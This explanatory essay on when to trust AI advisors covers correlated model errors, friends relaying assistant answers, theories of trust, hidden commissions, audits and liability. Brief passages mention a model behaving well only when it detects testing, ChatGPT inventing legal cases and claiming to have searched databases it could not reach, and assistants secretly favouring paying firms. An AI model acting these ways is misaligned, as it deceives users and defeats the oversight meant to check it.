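In the second row, every friend has become more accurate, but the group has become less accurate. No friend could notice the group's decline by checking their own record. In the third row, the assistant is accurate enough to make up for the lost independence, so a shared source doesn't always make a group worse.

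Friends who copy the assistant's answer outright add even less evidence. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 freely downloadable models to estimate quantities nobody could be expected to know exactly, and collected about 2.5 million answers. When they asked one model the same question repeatedly, the errors correlated at 0.906, so thirty answers gave about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers typically reduced the error by 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the errors had been unrelated and centred on the truth.

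The researchers also let copies of a model see one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. The spread of their answers shrank by 93%, but the error they shared hardly changed. These were fairly small models on very hard questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to the assistant on Owen's phone. But the result is a reason to be cautious about agreement in a group chat where everyone has consulted the same assistant.

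### Would it help to ask a different AI?

Checking one AI advisor's answer with another helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies, so improvement in the models won't necessarily make them more independent.

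Newer work finds the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more often than the average correlation between pairs of models would predict.

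Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Samples of ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent votes on tests of this kind, but the comparison favors people because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

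Forecasts seem to show even more overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions about events to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that their errors correlated at 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. I would not rely on this number, because some of the correlation must come from events that nobody could have predicted. Two forecasters who answer "50%" to every question will have perfectly correlated errors, because the same events surprise them both. The human figures also come from other research.

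There are exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that Claude's and Gemini's errors were almost unrelated across 62 tasks, with a correlation of 0.12, while a cluster of other models correlated at 0.90. But in Kohli's test, Claude and Gemini were the most alike of the 36 pairs. So Owen can't assume that two brands will make different mistakes on whatever he asks.

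Agreement between models still gives him some evidence that an answer is right. Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and 63% when it was split. According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the most popular answer is more likely to be right when the models' errors are weakly correlated, because wrong answers are then less likely to form a majority.

Users have trouble judging whether advisors who all agree are right, because unanimity looks the same either way. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how much dissent to expect from independent advisors. If twenty of them are each right 90% of the time, the majority will almost never be wrong, but at least two will disagree with the rest about 61% of the time. So if Owen consulted many assistants on hard questions and never saw a dissenter, he should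 suspect that they make the same errors.

Assistants that search the web may also agree because they all found the same page. Three assistants from three companies, asked about the market scuffle, could all be summarising one comment by somebody who wasn't there.

### When a person passes on the machine's answer

Owen can discount four friends who quote an assistant only if he knows they are quoting it. Nobody seems to have measured how often people pass on AI answers to friends without saying so. This would be hard to measure, because listeners can't report AI answers they didn't recognize as such, and speakers may have forgotten where they got the idea.

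The best evidence on how listeners respond comes from a study at a German savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), 27 bankers assessed personal loans as investments, first alone and then after seeing the risk rating of a model that predicted defaults. The bankers revised their assessments towards the model's, and their final recommendations matched the model's 70% of the time.

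The researchers then gave 130 of the bank's customers money to invest in ten of the loans. Each customer decided alone, received advice and decided again. The researchers told one group that the advice came from an AI, and a second group that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. A third group received the banker's advice with no mention of the AI.

Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved. Some of the advice differed between the groups, but on the four loans where it was identical, customers followed it 79% of the time with a banker and 68% without. Hiding the AI's involvement made no significant difference. The banker's involvement did not make the recommendations more accurate, and a follow-up online experiment suggested that people trusted the human source more on an emotional level.

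The extra trust helped customers here because most of the advice was sound, and those who had a banker earned more. With bad advice, it would have cost them money. The experiment took place in autumn 2021, before ChatGPT, with professional bankers and a program that did only one job. People would probably trust a friend for similar reasons, but nobody has run the experiment with friends. If people do trust friends this way, Dele's retelling will make the assistant's story more persuasive but no more likely to be true.

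### One model in millions of circles

If Ruth is wrong about the crate, she misleads Owen and perhaps a dozen other people. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users asked it about the same event, and it made the same mistake each time, it would mislead 1.2 million people, many of whom would then find that their friends agreed.

Deliberate manipulation could spread in the same way. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. The manipulation was so clumsy that users noticed at once. A small slant in answers about one company or candidate would be much harder to see, and comparing answers with friends wouldn't expose it if they used the same assistant.

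*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues against making AI the central judge of what counts as misinformation. An AI's designers can know that it has flagged the right claims only if they know its method is reliable, and they can know that only if they already know which claims should be flagged. The paper argues instead for many human intermediaries who pass on expert knowledge and challenge one another.

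People can partly escape this circle by testing a source on questions whose answers they later learn in some other way, as they do with weather forecasts. A bigger problem for the proposal is that human intermediaries can correct one another only if they don't make the same mistakes. If a reporter, a doctor and a councillor all consult the same model before they speak, the three of them may provide little more of a check than one would.

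It isn't clear how far this has already happened. Spiro looked for signs that ChatGPT had pulled the forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, towards the models' views. The forecasts moved that way, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth over time. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus attracts unusually skilled forecasters, so we can't infer much from the result about group chats.

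### When everybody shares a source that is right

Sharing a source is often harmless. Owen's friends all agree about the trains because they use the same timetable, and having some of them guess instead would help no one. A shared source can also reduce disagreement, as when Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In a study published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it in a three-round conversation. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The AI did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened. Friends might have struggled to do as well, because few people know enough about,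 for example, the collapse of a particular building to answer a believer's points.

This is strong evidence that an AI can correct a circle of friends who have misled one another, but weaker evidence about local rumours. The model had plenty of good material on the famous conspiracy theories because investigators and journalists have written about them at length. A persuasive AI can also lead people into error, as Jones and colleagues found when their AI talked students out of right answers.

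An assistant asked about a rumour from the market may find no source except the rumour itself. Suppose one neighbour writes in a public group that the seller pushed first. The assistant finds the post and repeats the claim, Dele reads out the assistant's answer, and the neighbour hears it from Dele and feels vindicated. Everyone now agrees, but the only evidence is the neighbour's own post. The assistant would help more by saying that it had found only one unconfirmed comment.

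A shared AI is most useful to a group when good evidence exists somewhere the friends haven't looked. If the evidence is instead the memory of someone who was nearby, relying on the AI can lead the group to overlook that person's account.

### "How do you know?"

Owen can find out most of what he needs by asking each friend, "How do you know?" Ruth will say she was there. If Dele is honest, he will say he asked his assistant, and Owen should then count Dele and the assistant as one source. If Dele says he also rang a stallholder, Owen should ask what the stallholder saw.

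The answers can change what he ought to believe. Suppose Ruth is four times as likely to report that nobody pushed anybody if that is what happened. If Owen treats the assistant and his four friends as five independent sources, their combined odds of 243 to 1 outweigh her report, and he will be about 98% confident that the seller pushed first. Once he learns that all four friends got the story from the assistant, the odds fall to 3 to 4, or about 43%, and Ruth's account becomes more likely.

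Some friends will say only that they read it somewhere, which is a common and honest answer. Owen can then ask whether they looked into it themselves or would have believed whatever they read. If a friend would have repeated the opposite story just as readily, Owen has learned which story is going round but has no more evidence about what happened at the stall.

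## Whether an AI advisor can earn trust

When Owen asks Ruth how she knows what happened at the stall, he has to trust her to answer honestly. She has had twenty years to earn that trust. An AI advisor might be right more often than she is and still not earn his trust, depending on what trust requires.

Some philosophers think no machine could earn trust. According to *Keep Trusting*, Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis also argue that talk of trust is misplaced here. But philosophers disagree about what trust is, and an AI has a better chance of earning it on some accounts than on others.

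### Four accounts of trust

For Baier, trusting someone means counting on her good will. Nobody has settled whether AI systems have motives, although developers can train them to behave as if they wished their users well. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, argues that an AI that reliably behaves honestly serves the same purpose as an honest person, whatever goes on inside it. One could say the same about good will, but good will is most useful in situations that nobody foresaw. If Ruth hears that Owen is about to lend money to a man who once cheated her, she will warn Owen without being asked. An assistant that only imitates good will might fail in a situation its training did not cover.

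The company might have some good will of its own, like the shopkeeper in Baier's example, at least while this doesn't conflict with its profits. But the shopkeeper may not need good will to be trusted. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor purely for her professionalism.

*From Trust to Trustworthiness* sets out Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness, which replaces good will with responsiveness. On this account, a trustworthy person is competent and, when someone is counting on her to do something, treats that as a reason to do it. People can build embankments against a river, but the river does not respond to their plans. Share traders do anticipate one another's plans, but only to look after themselves. Ruth, however, can realise that Owen will miss his train if she is late, and leave home early for that reason.

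An assistant can do something similar. If Owen writes that he will take a tablet tonight based on its answer, it may check more sources or tell him to ring a pharmacist. Researchers could test this by asking the same question with and without that sentence. But a company could also exploit such signs of dependence to work out which users would pay more or find it hardest to leave. An assistant would therefore have to respond to Owen's dependence in his interest, which is harder to test than whether it responds at all.

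Katherine Hawley argues that to trust someone is to take them to have made a commitment and to rely on them to meet it. If Ruth usually carries a spare umbrella, Owen may rely on that, but if she leaves it at home, she lets him down only if she said she would bring it. Companies can make commitments, so an AI company could be trustworthy in this sense even if its assistant could not. But a company can avoid breaking commitments by making hardly any. If it states in its terms of use that the assistant may be wrong about anything, it breaks no promise when the assistant gives Owen a wrong answer about his pension.

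Nguyen describes a kind of trust people can have in objects, which he calls an "unquestioning attitude". A climber who trusts her rope this way has stopped asking whether it will hold. Nguyen thinks people can feel something like betrayal when an object they trusted this way fails, much as they can feel betrayed by their own memory. He and his wife keep a shared shopping list online, and whichever of them is in the shop buys what is on it without question. Owen could easily come to treat an assistant this way. *Caveat usor Trust and Epsitemic Vigilance towards AI* (2023) accepts that people can trust AI this way, but doesn't conclude that they always should.

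Magnus argues that people should believe chatbots only after reflection. Nguyen is also cautious. He thinks limited beings can't question everything, but he describes gullibility as being too quick to let outside things into one's thinking. In his example of a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope, the climber needs to know how worn the rope is, and the manufacturer's intentions hardly matter. The intentions of the people behind an AI assistant matter more, because they can alter it remotely while someone is relying on it and may earn a commission on what it recommends.

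So an assistant can easily be the object of Nguyen's kind of trust, it might show the responsiveness Jones describes, and its maker's commitments can stand in for its own. Good will is the most doubtful of the four requirements. On all four accounts, Owen still needs evidence that his trust would be well placed.

### What 300 right answers prove

Suppose Owen checks 300 of his assistant's answers and finds no mistakes. Statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three. If n independent checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For 300 checks, that limit is about 1%.

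The rule comes from working out how lucky a worse source would have to be. If the assistant has a probability p of being wrong on each question, it has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting n answers right in a row. We want the error rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. An assistant that gets 1% of questions wrong has about a 4.9% chance of answering 300 without a mistake.

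By this measure the assistant has a far better record than Ruth. Owen has been able to check only four of her descriptions of events. All four were right, but that rules out only error rates above about 53%. This figure comes from the exact formula, because the shortcut is too rough for so few checks.

But the rule assumes that the 300 questions are a random sample of everything Owen asks, and people never check most of the advice they get. Suppose he asked 1,000 questions last year. The 300 he checked were about bus times, recipes and opening hours, and the other 700 were about his pension, his cough and his brother. If the assistant was wrong about 10% of those 700, it made 70 mistakes in 1,000 answers, or 7%, but Owen would have recorded none.

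Accuracy on easy questions also reveals little about accuracy on hard ones. If 290 of the checked questions were easy and 10 were hard, Owen has only 10 checks that bear on hard questions. The advisor's error rate on hard questions could be as high as 26%.

Updates also shorten the record. If the company replaced the model after the first 200 answers, only the last 100 come from the assistant Owen now uses, and the limit rises to 3%. Magnus adds that when a chatbot stops giving an answer the public has ridiculed, its developers may have improved the chatbot in general or fixed only that answer.

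The rule also fails if somebody chooses when the errors happen. A swindler who borrows £10 from Owen thirty times and always pays it back has not shown that he would repay £5,000, because he makes the small repayments to get the large loan. Similarly, a company could keep its assistant neutral for years while people learned to rely on it, then make it favour businesses that pay. A model might also behave well only when it detects that someone is testing it.

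A manipulator may even encourage people to check. Porter (2024), in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, describes how the American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones claimed that the US government had used "gay bombs" on its own troops, and told new listeners to look it up. Those who did found reputable news reports that the Pentagon had once tried to develop such a weapon to use against enemy soldiers. The reports didn't support his claim, but they were close enough to it to make him seem well informed. For the same reason, a company's record on tests it chose itself is weaker evidence than its record on tests an outsider chose.

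### Why the usual ways of vetting a source fail

Without a good record to go on, people use other signs to decide whether to believe what they read. Magnus considers five of these and argues that none works well for chatbots.

Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has only a model of what people write, with no independent connection to the world. One of his examples is a 2023 case in which two lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT had told one of them that it found the cases in legal databases, which it could not search. This part of his argument is weaker now that assistants can open the sources they cite.

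His point about style has held up better. People tend to learn a subject and its language together, so someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics. But a language model can write that way even when its answer is wrong.

People can also ask whether a claim is plausible. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which is implausible because the name doesn't include Popper or Lewis. But a plausible claim may still be a guess, and Magnus objects that chatbots don't mark their guesses. Owen should ask for confidence levels, because the best recent models can give fairly accurate ones.

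Another method is to test a source on things one already knows. Magnus calls this calibration, though he doesn't mean a match between confidence and accuracy. The test is useful with an ordinary expert because it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ran out exactly where the listener's did. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could describe a much-discussed problem in the philosophy of science quite well and then go badly wrong about a thesis that only a handful of papers mention. A model may become unreliable just where its user's knowledge runs out, because models tend to be most accurate on subjects that many people have written about, and users are most likely to know those subjects too.

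The last method is to consult several sources. Asking several chatbots helps less than it seems to, because they share many of their mistakes. Magnus asks why Owen should consult a chatbot at all if he is going to consult traditional sources as well. One answer is that a chatbot can find those sources in seconds. Magnus grants that there may be other methods, and that his argument doesn't prove that nobody should trust a chatbot.

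### How a friend earns her record

Owen has checked far fewer of Ruth's claims than his assistant's, but he has seen her in a wider range of situations, including some where the truth was inconvenient for her. For example, when he wanted to rent her cousin's flat, she told him about the damp, even though her cousin badly needed a tenant.

That one remark is better evidence of her loyalty than any number of correct bus times. A disloyal friend would get the bus times right too, so correct times have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't change the odds that she is loyal. But if a loyal friend would mention the damp 90% of the time and a disloyal one 15%, the remark has a likelihood ratio of 6. If Owen started with even odds, he should now be about 86% confident that she is loyal.

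Ruth's character also changes more slowly than software, and she can't easily choose which parts of her behaviour Owen sees. But researchers can ask the assistant the same question thousands of times, changing one detail each time, which nobody can do with a friend. In principle, outsiders could test an assistant's loyalty more thoroughly than Owen could test Ruth's, though he could not run those tests alone.

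### Trusting the assistant and trusting its maker

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that users are trusting both an assistant and its developer. This trust is justified only if users have good reason to think that both are competent and aligned with their interests and values. In one example, a user regards his assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit his tastes, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access to him. The assistant could be entirely competent and still not deserve his trust.

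The paper calls for evidence at three levels. Developers should test how people respond to an assistant as well as what it can do. Companies should document their testing and have teams that didn't build the product do some of it. Regulators and outside auditors should then check the companies, which have commercial reasons to present themselves well. Manzini and colleagues note that a company can improve its reputation as soon as it signs a set of principles, and often suffers little if it breaks them.

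Separating competence from alignment is the most useful part of this framework, because a record of right answers is mainly evidence of competence. The paper is less persuasive about why "trust" is the right word. It argues that AI is complex and hard to predict, and that uncertainty is part of trust. But farmers are uncertain about the weather too, and as Nguyen points out, it can disappoint them without betraying them. Justified trust, in this paper's sense, also depends on the evidence the user has, so Owen could be justified in trusting a biased assistant if its makers had hidden the bias well.

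Marchal and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Manzini's, say more about what a trustworthy assistant would do. They ask for three properties:

- Competence: the assistant meets agreed standards in each field, and keeps its knowledge up to date. If it learns that there is a new pope, for example, it should also revise what it says about the Church's views.
- Falsifiability: it can show what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would change its conclusion.
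- Epistemic virtue: it avoids false statements, admits the limits of its knowledge and revises its views when the evidence changes.

Falsifiability would help Owen most. If he asked about the scuffle, an assistant that met this standard would tell him that its account rests on one comment from someone who may not have been there, and that a longer video could refute it. Marchal and colleagues concede that a model's account of its own reasoning can be a plausible story made up afterwards. They hope that researchers will one day trace the real computation. Owen doesn't need to wait for that, because he can open the comment and see whether it supports the answer. He needs the model's actual reasoning mainly when he suspects that something else, such as a payment, influenced the answer.

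An assistant could have all three properties and still mislead him by choosing which true things to mention. Marchal and colleagues address this partly by also requiring that AI serve people's long-term interest in thinking well. They admit that this can conflict with what users want and with a business that makes money by keeping them talking, but don't resolve the conflict. They also leave it to the public to decide what error rate is too high in fields such as medicine. That is reasonable, since their employer sells AI assistants, but no one can yet use the framework to determine whether a particular assistant passes.

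The paper also suggests that AI could be an "epistemic backstop" against deception, the role Rini gave to recordings. AI might do this well for a politician's claim about unemployment, which it can compare with official figures, but it can't for the scuffle, because it depends on the same testimony that Owen wants to check.

### When somebody pays for the recommendation

Suppose Owen asks an AI assistant which broadband deal to choose. Several would suit him, and one of the companies pays the assistant's maker for every new customer. If the assistant recommends that company, everything it tells him may be true, in which case no test of factual accuracy would reveal the bias. If the deal costs £4 a month more than an equally good one, Owen loses £48 a year and will probably never notice. A million customers like him would lose £48 million a year.

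A labelled advertisement next to an assistant's answer may leave the answer unchanged. Advertising becomes a problem when payment affects what the assistant recommends, or when the company earns more by keeping people in conversation. Subscriptions remove the advertiser, but the company still has a reason to keep people in conversation because it wants them to renew.

Baier suggests that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it. Owen could apply a similar test by asking whether he would still accept the recommendation if he knew exactly how the assistant had arrived at it. Ruth's advice about the flat passes easily, but the broadband advice would fail as soon as he learned about the commission.

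### What could replace a friend's fear of disgrace

If Ruth misled Owen for money, she could lose his friendship and the respect of their mutual friends. An AI assistant has no such relationships to lose, so people have looked for other penalties to discourage it from misleading users.

Audits are the most promising remedy for hidden payments. Auditors could ask an assistant the broadband question 1,000 times with the paying company among the options, and another 1,000 times with the same deal under an invented name. If the assistant chose the deal 60% of the time under the real name and 50% under the invented one, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A company might have an innocent explanation, such as a reputation for better service, but it would have to defend that explanation. Owen chooses a broadband supplier only once every few years, so he could never detect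 the pattern himself.

An audit deters a company only if the penalty is large enough. If a company earns £20 million a year from hidden commissions and auditors have a one-in-five chance of catching it, the fine has to exceed £100 million for honesty to be more profitable.

Published evaluations can help users choose between assistants with less effort. They are most useful when outsiders set the questions, report the results by topic and repeat the tests after each update.

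Liability gives companies a reason to prevent mistakes that no audit has found. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. This was an easy case because the chatbot had misstated its own company's policy, the passenger had a screenshot, and his loss was simple to calculate. Owen would find it much harder to prove what he had lost through bad advice about his brother.

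The law could also impose a duty of loyalty, like the one that bars a lawyer from secretly taking money from the other side. Jack Balkin proposed something similar for companies that hold people's data in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that such companies' directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit when the company exploits its users. That problem is serious for a company funded by advertising but less so for one whose users pay for advice, and a clear ban on hidden commissions would avoid much of it.

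Control over an assistant's memory also protects users. If Owen can see, correct and delete what the assistant has stored about him, the company that runs it has less information to exploit. He can also ask a question with the memory switched off and see whether the recommendation changes. These controls don't make the answers more accurate, and if he deletes everything, he may also delete his proof of bad advice. He would do well to keep his own copy of anything important.

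### When the company changes hands

People who confide in an assistant also depend on whoever owns it next. If the company behind Owen's assistant goes bankrupt, its users' stored conversations may be among the most valuable things it has left to sell to repay its creditors. A buyer who wanted to sell insurance or advertising could learn a lot from those conversations.

Owen told the assistant about his debts because the company had promised to keep his chats private, but the buyer has not promised him that. On Hawley's view, Owen could trust the buyer with his chats only if it took on the old company's commitments. He would be safer still if he could delete the chats before the sale.

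The risk that what people tell an assistant could be sold has little bearing on whether its answers are true, but it matters a lot in deciding whether to tell it secrets. Friends can betray confidences too, but if Ruth went bankrupt, nobody could sell what Owen had told her to pay her debts.

### Admitting an assistant topic by topic

Owen doesn't have to accept or reject an assistant as a whole. His doctor may be in his small circle for health and nothing else. He can reasonably accept an assistant's word on a topic without checking if the current version has a good record on questions of that kind, its mistakes would do little harm or soon come to light, and nobody who controls it gains from a wrong answer. If he can't find out whether a condition holds, he should check the answer. On this basis, he might treat different topics as follows:

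| Topic | What matters most | Accept without checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes and opening hours | Mistakes are cheap and he soon finds out | Yes |
| What a diagnosis means | Independent tests on medical questions | Usually, but not before starting or stopping a medicine |
| Which product to buy | Whether anyone pays for the recommendation | Only if an outside audit finds no bias |
| What happened at the market | Whether a witness or a recording lies behind the answer | No |

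Secrets need a different test, because the danger comes from what Owen tells the assistant. Until he can be sure that deletion works and that a new owner would have to keep the old one's promises, he should tell it only what he could bear to have a stranger read.

Many friends would fail these tests as well. Ruth knows no more about medicines than Owen does, so he shouldn't take her word about them, but she would probably tell him that. Karen Jones thinks we want reliable people to show us what we can count on them for. If an assistant did this reliably, it would be much easier to trust it on some topics and not on others.

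### The case for keeping it outside

Even if an assistant met every condition, Owen might have reasons to keep it out of the circle. Morin-Martel argues in *Full-Blooded Trust as a Respectful Attitude* that trusting someone because you believe she is trustworthy always involves a kind of respect for her. Checking what an assistant says insults nobody, but Ruth could reasonably feel insulted if Owen ran everything she told him past an assistant, even if it was more accurate than she was.

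An assistant can also stop being reliable without warning. Nguyen compares unquestioning trust to two countries opening their borders to each other, which makes life easier for both but exposes each to the other's troubles. If Owen has stopped questioning the assistant, a bad update or a new owner's preferences will affect him at once, along with millions of other people. Friends who all accept the assistant's answers also stop being independent sources for one another. Marchal and colleagues worry that people who hand over their thinking will become worse at it, which would make them less able to notice that the assistant had changed.

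Distrusting AI advisors for these reasons would hurt some people more than others. Someone who doubts an assistant's medical advice can ask a doctor in the family if they have one, but someone who has nobody else to ask may go without advice. Manzini and colleagues warn that distrust could widen such inequalities, especially if it is concentrated among older people or communities that earlier technologies have harmed.

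But Owen can keep an assistant outside the circle and still use it as often as he likes, treating its answers as leads to check, as a journalist treats a tip. If the assistant is wrong once in a hundred answers and each check takes three minutes, he will spend about five hours checking for every mistake he catches. That is worthwhile if the mistake would have cost him his savings, but far too long if it would only have spoiled a sauce.
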